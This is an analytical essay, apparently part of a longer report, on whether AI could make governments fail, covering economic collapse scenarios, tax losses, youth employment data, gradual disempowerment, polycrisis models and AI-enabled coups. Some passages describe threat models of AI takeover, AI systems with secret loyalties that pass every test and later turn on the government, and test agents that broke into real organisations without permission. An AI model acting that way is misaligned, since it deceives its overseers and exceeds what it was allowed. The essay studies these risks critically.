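The best-known fast scenario is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a February essay by CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm. It is written as if in June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. The firm calls this a scenario, not a prediction, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause that week's dip in the market.

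In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers spend less or take lower-paid work, which pushes down wages in those jobs too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. Companies that sell to these people lose income and cut more staff. The effect on spending is large because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending.

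Software companies are the first to default on their loans, and some of the losses reach life insurers, which had invested households' savings in that debt. Doubts then spread to the $13 trillion mortgage market. These homeowners had good jobs when they took out their loans, whereas many of the mortgages that failed in 2008 were bad from the start. By 2028 federal revenue is 12 per cent below official projections, and Congress is still arguing about a tax on AI computing.

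CitriniResearch describes this as a loop with "no natural brake", which is the weakest part of the scenario. Suppose each round of job losses causes another round *r* times as large. Then:

**total job losses = first round ÷ (1 − *r*)**

If *r* is 0.5, a first round of one million lost jobs grows to two million in total. If *r* is 0.8, the total is five million. The losses continue without limit only if *r* is at least 1, and CitriniResearch does not estimate *r*.

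The essay's own example also suggests that demand may fall by less than wages do. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million, but half of that goes to AI suppliers and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Demand falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the workers did. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that rich owners of capital save more, so spending could stay too low for years.

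Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that software jobs were increasing and that nobody could forecast job losses with such certainty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also notes that employment in a field exposed to AI may grow if lower prices bring in enough new customers. CitriniResearch answers that AI will be able to do the new jobs too. That depends on how capable AI becomes, which the history of earlier technologies can't establish.

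### What the federal budget would lose

The United States is a good test case because its federal government depends heavily on taxes on wages. The table shows approximate revenue for the 2025 fiscal year. It counts two-thirds of income tax as coming from work, an assumption based on wages making up roughly two-thirds of the income on American tax returns.

| Tax | Revenue in 2025 | Share of total | Loss if labour income falls by a fifth |
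|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | $2.66 trillion | 51% | $0.35 trillion |
| Payroll taxes | $1.75 trillion | 33% | $0.35 trillion |
| Corporate income tax | $0.45 trillion | 9% | None |
| Customs duties and other | $0.38 trillion | 7% | None |
| Total | $5.23 trillion | 100% | $0.70 trillion (13%) |

CitriniResearch's figures fit this calculation. In its scenario, labour's share of output drops from 56 to 46 per cent, a fall of 18 per cent. By the same method, this would reduce government revenue by 12 per cent. The loss would be larger if mainly well-paid people lost their jobs, because they pay higher rates of income tax. If income tax on wages fell by 30 per cent instead of 20, total revenue would fall by about 17 per cent.

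Federal revenue fell by about that much in 2009, after the financial crisis. The government borrowed the difference and kept working, and by 2013 it was collecting more than before the crisis. A permanent loss would be harder to cover by borrowing.

Taxes on capital could replace the lost revenue. American employees earn roughly $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits, so if that fell by a fifth and total output stayed the same, $3 trillion would go to the owners of capital instead. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15 per cent of such income, or $0.45 trillion, which is $0.25 trillion less than the $0.70 trillion it would lose. To close the gap, it would need to tax the new capital income at between 23 and 24 per cent. To replace the whole $0.70 trillion through corporate tax instead, it would need to collect about 2.6 times as much corporate tax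 as it does now.

Replacing half of the workers' lost income would cost $1.5 trillion a year, more than the lost revenue. Together with the remaining gap, that would raise the deficit from about 6 per cent of national output to nearly 12 per cent. The deficit was about 15 per cent in 2020, but people expected it to be temporary.

CitriniResearch concedes that the United States wouldn't default, because it borrows in a currency it can print. Printing money can still cause inflation, as it did in the last years of the Soviet Union, although inflation is less likely when spending is weak and AI makes many things cheaper. American states and individual countries that use the euro can't print money. In the scenario, investors begin to doubt the bonds of American states that rely on income tax.

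Countries without AI companies would be in more danger, because the profits that replace their workers' wages could end up abroad, where those countries can't easily tax them. In CitriniResearch's scenario, India loses much of its software outsourcing business, which earns more than $200 billion a year from exports. The rupee falls 18 per cent in four months, and the International Monetary Fund starts preliminary talks with the government. The fast mechanism is more likely to cause state failure in a poorer country that sells office work to richer ones than in the United States.

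Dynan and colleagues are more optimistic about the American budget over thirty years. In their harshest scenario, AI permanently displaces 6 per cent of workers and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. Federal debt still ends up 49 percentage points of GDP below the officially projected 175 per cent, because the economy grows faster than many kinds of federal spending. They admit that the improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress would probably let spending rise with the economy. Their forecast differs from CitriniResearch's mostly in whether consumers keep spending enough and in how fast jobs disappear, which takes three decades in theirs and about two years in CitriniResearch's.

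Even a severe slump would cause state failure only if it led to a political breakdown. American unemployment rose above 10.2 per cent in late 1982 and in the spring of 2020 without causing one. In Greece it passed 27 per cent in 2013, after the economy had shrunk by about a quarter, but the police and tax offices kept working and voters changed the government at elections. Mass unemployment helped bring Hitler to power in Germany in 1933, but the result was a change of regime, and the new regime had far more control over the country than the old one. These cases fit the finding by Goldstone and colleagues that economic conditions added little to their forecasts of instability. In CitriniResearch's scenario, protesters blockade AI companies for three weeks, but nobody disputes who commands the army.

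### The jobs figures for 2026

The scenario's layoffs begin in early 2026, so there is already some evidence about its first step. The most cited study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, uses payroll records for millions of American workers. Its August 2026 update found no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but it did find that by June, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than expected from the trend among less exposed people of the same age. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier.

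*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that since November 2022, employment in this age group has fallen 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and risen 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Companies seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than firing the ones they have.

The Stanford researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. According to a Chinese commentary, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), they caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it started before generative AI was in wide use, and that it is larger in their payroll data than in some national surveys. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point about timing.

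Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. New graduates did no worse relative to older graduates, or to young people without degrees, than in earlier summers. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations where remote work is common, which is a possible alternative explanation to AI.

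This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford finding, because young people who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may avoid unemployment by taking one in another occupation.

Canadian data give more reason to doubt that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for workers under 30 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall in the more exposed jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises earlier national studies from Denmark and the United States that also found no clear effect on total employment.

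AI may already be making it harder for people who lose their jobs to find new ones. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that since 2025, Americans whom the bank classed as probably displaced by AI have searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. But the survey didn't ask why people had lost their jobs, so Goldman inferred AI's role from their occupation and industry.

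AI is probably reducing entry-level jobs in some occupations, though by how much is uncertain. Workers aged 22 to 25 pay a small share of all taxes, so even if AI caused the whole Stanford gap, the government would lose little tax revenue. The figures also don't prove the scenario wrong, because its surge in unemployment doesn't come until 2027.

### A government that doesn't need its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow mechanism that doesn't require a recession, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. They follow the historian Charles Tilly in thinking that this need helped push states to provide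 schools and extend political rights. Like Amodei, they add that even a dictator depends on people who can refuse orders.

AI could remove these needs one at a time. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers, and AI systems could write and interpret the laws. This could happen without power-seeking AI, because each company or ministry gains by using AI in place of people, and those that refuse lose out to competitors that use it.

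In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably and still vote, but politicians rely on AI advice that few people understand, and elections have less and less effect. In the more severe one, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They add that this could plausibly lead to human extinction, but that is a much larger claim than a loss of influence, and they argue for it less fully.

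Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people make them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. A government would then gain nothing financially from good schools, and a company would gain nothing from training beginners. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then replace increasingly senior staff. The Stanford figures look like the start of that process, but they aren't evidence for the later stages.

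### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. They think this happens because a government with oil money doesn't need to develop a population it can tax. Oil provides about 75 per cent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway, while corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries start to depend on AI companies as heavily as those states depend on oil. Corporate taxes provide 9 per cent of federal revenue in the United States, so there is no sign of such dependence there yet.

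Their own examples show that oil money alone doesn't decide how a government treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who made this comparison, think such differences depend on how threatened rulers feel. Such a threat is Drago and Laine's second reason for rulers to look after people, and it can remain even if the first reason disappears.

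The effect of resource wealth also depends on a country's institutions. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that resource wealth may harm democracy only in particular periods or places, since the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. This evidence suggests that an established democracy with large AI revenues would have a good chance of ending up like Norway, which has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. Drago and Laine reply that AI is a stronger curse than oil, because it doesn't run out and because it could replace the people whom even an oil state needs to run its offices and army.

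Equatorial Guinea's government neglects its people, but the state has not failed. It collects its oil money, and its security services keep control. Choosing not to run good schools is different from being unable to run them. So even if everything Kulveit and colleagues fear comes true, the slow mechanism may produce a strong state that neglects its people. For those people, this could be worse than state failure and last much longer.

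Oil money doesn't make a government safe, however. Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya had plenty of it in 2011, but fell after soldiers and officials defected and NATO bombed the forces that stayed loyal. Such a collapse would be less likely if AI replaced those soldiers and officials.

### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this leave out most of what people would do in response. He objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The feedback in them always makes the problem worse, when in reality strikes, protests and new laws could slow or reverse it. People may also react before the technology arrives, because they act on what they expect, just as a bank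 can fail simply because its customers believe it will. The market's response to the CitriniResearch essay was perhaps a small example of such a reaction.

The criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments would fear falling behind rival countries. Resistance might fail for these reasons, but the scenario should still include it. Jedlička's argument is only partly reassuring, because if people fight back, a quiet loss of influence becomes less likely but serious conflict becomes more likely, and conflict is a more familiar route to state failure.

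In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that a permanent underclass can't last in a country that stays democratic. Dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite American voters of both parties, and if AI hurt most of them, the government would have to respond. Fortune (2026) made the same point about the CitriniResearch scenario, noting that every consumer also has a vote. A survey of 12,000 Americans, cited by Dynan and colleagues, supports this argument. Asked how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work, 39 per cent chose guaranteed public jobs, 31 per cent chose a monthly payment to every adult, and only 6 per cent wanted no general help from the government.

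Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives it more power over them. They would still have votes, but the government would lose less by ignoring or weakening those votes if it didn't need their work or taxes.

Pensioners depend heavily on state payments and no longer work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. So people can keep political power without doing paid work, at least while elections are fair. But pensioners have an advantage that a permanently unemployed population wouldn't have, because, as Dynan and colleagues point out, Americans think of these benefits as something people have earned by working.

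Barak's argument also depends on elections staying fair, and he worries they may not. AI officials wouldn't leak, resign or expose wrongdoing if a president told them to go after his opponents, and he thinks Congress and the courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive. Voters would therefore do better to secure their share of AI's profits, and legal limits on how the government uses AI, while the government still needs human workers and officials, because a general strike has little effect once it can run without them.

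## Several smaller crises that reinforce one another

Governments have often survived a crisis by drawing on help or resources that the crisis had not affected. Foreign troops built Ebola clinics in Liberia, the US Congress could borrow to pay unemployment benefits in 2020, and Costa Rica's officials went back to paper after a cyberattack. If a slump, a cyberattack and an epidemic happened at once, a government might have no spare staff, money or allies to deal with any of them.

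A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and so do more harm than they would separately. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2026) warns that the word has picked up several meanings, some of which conflict. Under the definition used here, three disasters in one year are not a polycrisis if none of them makes another worse.

### Bales's three claims

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, applies the idea to AI in three claims:

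1. AI will cause several different harms.
2. These harms will interact, so that the total is much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares this to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers look for possible failures without having to prove they will happen. He also sets aside most of the ways AI could help, such as better cyber defence, because he is interested in futures where things go badly. The paper can therefore show that the scenario is coherent, but not how likely it is.

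Bales makes three assumptions about the coming decades, and doesn't argue for them:

- **Many centres of power.** No government or company becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else.
- **A pace people can follow.** Change speeds up, but not so much that people with AI tools can no longer respond to it.
- **No insatiable AI agents.** AI systems act on their own in many jobs, but none tries to take over the world in order to make more paperclips.

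These assumptions rule out the more dramatic AI scenarios, so the damage has to start with fairly ordinary AI used by ordinary governments, companies and criminals.

The first claim is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, weapons, lost wages, concentrated wealth, surveillance, disinformation and accidents, and only some of them have to happen.

For the second claim, he could have gone through the harms in pairs. Hackers might steal weapon designs, for example. He relies instead on a more general mechanism, in which one harm weakens society's ability to deal with the others. This could happen in four ways:

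- **Unrest.** Inequality leaves many ambitious people shut out of the elite, and they turn against it with support from the poor.
- **Exhaustion.** Officials and experts who are busy with one emergency can't work on the next. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's health service had little capacity to spare.
- **Insulated elites.** People with private hospitals and gated communities feel less of the harm, so they have less reason to stop it.
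- **Bad information.** People who can't agree on what is happening can't agree on what to do about it.

Exhaustion has the best evidence, because the pandemic tested it in many countries at once. The evidence on unrest is mixed. Inequality did not significantly improve the forecasts by Goldstone and colleagues, but they also thought that rebels win where the elite has split. How well wealth insulates people probably depends on the harm. People with money can pay for an alternative to a closed public hospital more easily than they can avoid a pandemic or a failed payment system.

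Bales admits that the third claim is speculative. He describes three routes to permanent ruin: a few people or states could gain lasting control, competition could push everyone to hand decisions to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or AI agents could seize power from a society too disorganised to stop them. Here he drops his starting assumptions, including the one about many centres of power.

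None of these endings is state failure, and in the first one some states become much stronger. Bales mentions that a country could go through both conditions in turn, if a coup toppled a weak government and the new rulers used AI to build a powerful state. His second claim matters most to the question of whether governments will fail. A person can believe that AI will leave governments less able to cope with emergencies without believing that humanity's future is at stake.

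### Slow erosion and a final push

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reaches a similar view from the study of complex systems. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society. Eventually a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. As in Tainter's account of Rome, the trigger could be something a healthier society would have survived.

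Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

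In Bales's model, the interacting harms can add up to a catastrophe without a final push of this kind. Kasirzadeh's version is easier to picture but depends on more, because the attack has to succeed on three continents at once. Real attackers have never cut off power to a whole country for long.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past collapses were local and people recovered from them. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local problem can become a global one. But the same connections also carried vaccines and loans, and no government lost control of its country because of the disease. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes her model more realistic, and proposes that regulators in each sector share data on how harms are building up, much as financial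 regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she doesn't specify which warning signs they should look for, and without those the regulators wouldn't know when to act.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for risks that build up as people use AI systems repeatedly, even if no single conversation breaks a rule. Such risks could be one source of the erosion Kasirzadeh describes, but evidence of harm to users would not be evidence that a society is close to collapse.

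### How much difference interaction makes

Suppose that a country has a 10 per cent chance each year of each of three crises: a deep slump, a crippling cyberattack and a violently disputed election. If the three are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a slump raises the chance of the cyberattack to 30 per cent, because the government has cut its security staff, and that the two together raise the chance of a disputed election to 50 per cent. Then:

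**chance of all three = chance of the first × chance of the second after the first × chance of the third after both**

The answer is 1.5 per cent, fifteen times as much. But the first shock may also prompt people to build defences against the next, an effect called damping.

| Case | Slump | Cyberattack after a slump | Disputed election after both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
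| Each shock makes the next more likely | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Each shock prompts defences against the next | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Defences after the slump only | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.25% |

With damping at every link, the sequence is a tenth as likely as if the shocks were independent. In the last row, breaking one link cuts the risk to a sixth of the reinforcing case, even though the final link is unchanged.

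A strong interaction between crises could still be hard to notice. If the chance of the cyberattack stays at 10 per cent in years without a slump, its overall chance rises only from 10 to 12 per cent. Someone who studied only cyberattacks would see almost no change, even though the combination had become fifteen times as likely.

Bales's second claim is about the size of the harm as well as its probability. Suppose each shock costs 1 per cent of national output on its own, but all three together cost 10 per cent instead of 3, because nobody is left to do the repairs. The expected loss from the combination is then 50 times what it would be if the shocks were independent and their costs added up.

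Real countries show both patterns. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government changed the law to let laboratories get new tests approved quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 the country was testing for COVID-19 on a large scale weeks before most others. On a smaller scale, AISI tightened its controls after its own incident with AI agents. Bales accepts in a footnote that dramatic AI accidents could lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms. He leaves such cases out because he is describing a future in which the bad interactions outweigh the good ones, so his paper doesn't show which kind is more common.

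### Barak's "hot mess"

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes very badly, the cause will be a combination of factors, which he calls a "hot mess". He compares it to the First World War. None of the countries involved intended a four-year global conflict, but existing tensions and one immediate trigger produced it.

His July 2026 essay gives one rough outline of how the mess might develop. The table compares that outline with events up to December 2026.

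| Step in the story | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not | Partly. Fewer young people work in some exposed occupations, but there are no mass job losses |
| Angry voters slow the building of data centres, computing power runs short, and companies keep it for their richest customers | Partly. AI is unpopular with voters of both American parties, but that hasn't caused a general shortage |
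| Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic | Partly. Britain's prime minister called the attack on the benefits department AI-enabled, but the government hasn't said who was behind it |
| The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so that only the AI companies and the security services use them | No. Companies kept releasing new models |
| People hear rumours of powerful secret models, fed by cases in which such models acted in the outside world without permission | Yes, for the cases. Agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests broke into real organisations |
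| China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme to build superhuman AI | Not visibly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August |
| One side thinks it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first | No |

The right-hand column gives evidence that some of these events can happen, but little evidence about whether one would cause the next. For instance, the 2026 break-ins by AI agents happened without any ban on public models, so secrecy did not cause them.

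In Barak's story, the government's panic does more damage than the terrorist attack. A ban on new models might well stop the next group of terrorists, but it would also hide the most powerful systems from everyone outside a few buildings and give China a reason to fear them. The simple table of probabilities can't show that the same decision reduces one risk and increases another. Barak sees this trade-off in AI policy generally, since spreading AI widely to avoid concentrated power can help attackers. His story also poses a problem for those who want to restrict access to buy time for defences, though a narrow restriction on help with biological weapons would be much less likely to start an arms race than a ban on every new model.

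The last step is the hardest to believe. Barak compares the mood to the race for the hydrogen bomb, but that race ended without a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use that lead to attack. He suggests AI might be different because nuclear powers could fear that new defences will soon make their weapons useless. That fear would have to outweigh the risk of retaliation from weapons that still work.

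Barak's guess about the category is also more likely to be right than it looks, because he defines a hot mess as both "none of the above" and "all of the above", which covers almost any bad outcome without a single clear cause. His particular story is much less likely than the category, since every step in it has to happen. He calls the story a rough outline and thinks things will more likely than not turn out well.

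### Attack from outside, capture from within, and accident

A government in such a crisis would also have to work out what was causing it. AI could destabilise a state when foreign enemies use it to attack, when people inside the state use it to seize power, or when systems the state depends on break down on their own. These can look the same at first. If the power fails in a capital city on the night of a close election, the cause could be a foreign army, a faction in the security services or faulty software. Retaliating against a foreign country for a software fault could start a war, while treating sabotage as a fault would leave the saboteurs free to try again.

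This kind of confusion occurred in Romania in 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with about 23 per cent. Romanian intelligence services then reported a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the constitutional court annulled the whole election. Its reasons included the hidden use of digital technology and AI in the campaign.

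Many people blamed Russia. Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. The campaign apparently ended up helping Georgescu. The case is weak evidence about AI because nobody has established how many votes any of this changed, and the public evidence was mostly about coordinated accounts and paid influencers.

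The Romanian case is better evidence about how one crisis leads to another. The annulment was meant to protect the election, but it convinced many of Georgescu's supporters that the state had stolen the election. Thousands protested, and more protested when officials barred him from the new election. Romania still voted again in May 2025. Nicușor Dan won, and a court rejected his opponent's challenge. The police, courts and tax offices worked throughout, so this was a political crisis in a functioning state.

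The most detailed account of capture from within is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. It describes three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader, even against the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its systems build successors that secretly serve him. Armies eventually buy robots that pass every test and later turn on the government.
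- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into the army's machines.

Plotters might not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. Machines loyal to one person would not refuse orders as Soviet soldiers did in August 1991, and would also be useful against strikes and protests afterwards.

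This scenario requires much more capable AI than the others. Forethought assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It says these abilities are far beyond those of AI in 2025. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" within five years at perhaps 50 per cent. That is one person's judgement, and an army would still have to buy the robots and put them in charge of enough weapons. Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup.

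A successful coup of this kind would change the regime and probably leave the state with more control than before. State failure is more likely if the coup only partly succeeds and two groups of machines fight for different leaders. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought's Rose Hadshar says that growing economic inequality and a public that understands less and less of what is going on could concentrate power just as dangerously as a deliberate seizure, and that each of the three could make the others more likely.

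Accidents can spread in minutes when automated systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour. Trading programs had been selling to one another faster than people could follow. The recovery began after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. A short pause was enough because the companies were as sound as they had been that morning, but a power grid or a hospital would be harder to restart.

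### What would count against the model

The most obvious objection to all these models is that they are hard to disprove. If nothing terrible happens, a believer can always say that the harms are still building up. The models also set no limit on which harms can be included. Bales acknowledges that one could split any harm into as many as one likes, for instance by counting Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's, and asks only that the division be natural and useful. That standard is loose enough that when one expected harm fails to appear, a believer can replace it with another. A longer list makes it more likely that some of the harms will happen, but it doesn't show whether they will make one another worse.

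Jedlička makes the same complaint about one-sided feedback against Kasirzadeh. This is a little unfair, since her diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and she says it is an open question at what point corrective feedback stops working. But he is right that nobody in her 2040 story successfully resists or repairs anything. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions. For example, the European Union has stronger social protection against job losses, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI. If he is right, the same shock is less likely to bring down many countries at once, and those that cope better could help the rest.

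Countries can also recover after several shocks in a row. Sri Lanka cut taxes in 2019, lost its tourists to the pandemic in 2020, banned chemical fertiliser in 2021 and faced soaring fuel prices in 2022. These problems made one another worse. The government stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022, and in July protesters occupied the president's house and he fled the country. But parliament chose a successor within a week of his resignation, the International Monetary Fund agreed a loan, and voters elected a new president in 2024.

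Lebanon recovered far more slowly. Its banks collapsed in 2019, an explosion destroyed much of Beirut's port in 2020, and it had no president for more than two years from October 2022. A soldier's pay fell from roughly $800 a month to about $100, and the United States and Qatar gave money to keep the army together. Without that help, soldiers might have looked for another paymaster.

How long recovery takes is something that researchers could measure. If shocks arrive at random, then:

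**share of shocks that arrive before recovery from the last one = 1 − *e*^(−shocks per year × years to recover)**

If shocks come every five years on average and recovery takes a year, about 18 per cent of them arrive before recovery from the previous one is complete. If AI made shocks come every two years and recovery also took two years, the share would be 63 per cent. The model would be less credible if recovery times stayed the same or got shorter while AI-related shocks became more common, and more credible if each recovery took longer than the last.

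Researchers could also compare countries. Suppose that 40 similar countries suffer one kind of large AI-related shock, and that a second kind normally hits one country in ten. By chance alone, about four of the 40 would suffer both. If the first shock tripled the risk of the second, as in the invented example, about 12 would. If the number stayed near the level expected by chance as cases accumulated, or fell below it because governments had learned from the first shock, that would be evidence against the claim that AI's harms reinforce one another. A high number would be weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because badly governed countries tend to suffer more shocks of every kind.

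Nobody has enough cases for such a comparison yet. Britain and the United States experienced several of the harms in 2026, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, fewer jobs for young people in exposed occupations and a surge of lawsuits, but these seem to have happened mostly independently. Britain's benefits department restored its main online service in six days, and American courts were not measurably slower. There is no good evidence so far that any of these harms made another worse. The harms were also fairly mild, and Kasirzadeh would expect the interactions to become obvious only after the damage had built up for years.

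## Whether being hard to imagine counts against a scenario

A reader who sees courts and benefit offices working in 2026 may struggle to picture the same country unable to govern. Some people who warn about AI expect this reaction and think it explains why others dismiss them.

### Pessimism aversion and the "wacky" scenario

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman describes telling about a dozen technology founders and chief executives that AI could eliminate jobs and enable new cyberweapons. This was a few years after he helped start DeepMind. They stared blankly, asked why the economic indicators showed none of this, and moved on. Shortly before COVID-19, he attended a university seminar where a professor argued that one person could probably already kill a billion people with a synthetic pathogen. The audience objected that such pathogens must be hard to make, or that someone must be able to control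 them. Everyone then went to dinner, where Suleyman, though shaken, chatted as usual.

He calls this reaction pessimism aversion. The glossary of *The Coming Wave* defines it as a tendency, particularly among elites, to ignore, play down or reject accounts that seem too negative. A review in *Issues in Science and Technology* interprets it as a claim about motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes shape what they believe.

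The two stories don't show that the audiences reasoned badly. It was fair to ask why the indicators showed nothing, and even in 2026 American payroll data show no widespread loss of jobs to AI. The objection about pathogens has held up fairly well too, since only about one novice in twenty completed the core tasks with AI in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Discomfort may have made people quick to object, but that doesn't affect whether they were right. The label is also hard to test, because Suleyman could apply it to anyone who disagrees with him. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book, accepts that leaders tend to reject negative accounts but still finds this one too alarmist. Suleyman himself admits that many past doomsayers were wrong.

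Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks readers of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He warns that what follows will feel "wacky" to people who find this hard to imagine, then tries to make it easier to imagine. He estimates that the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, over a thousand times as many as Google has employees. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet attacking civilisation through the internet.

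Karnofsky's remark is about a takeover by AI, not about governments losing control as dangerous tools spread. He is close to the sceptics on ordinary disruption. He thinks civilisation is fairly robust, since it went through two world wars and enormous social change without seeming to come near collapse, and he says it is easy to prepare for challenges that never come. His comparison makes the outcome vivid, but it isn't evidence that AI systems would turn on people, a question he leaves to other posts.

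### What the experiments found

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but didn't change their predictions of the team's wins and losses. It made no difference whether students also explained the result they had imagined.

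Imagining Carter or Ford winning can't have made both men more likely to win, so at least some students changed their estimates for no good reason. The study shows that imagining an event can raise people's estimates of its probability. But anyone could picture either man as president, so the study didn't test whether people underrate events they can't imagine.

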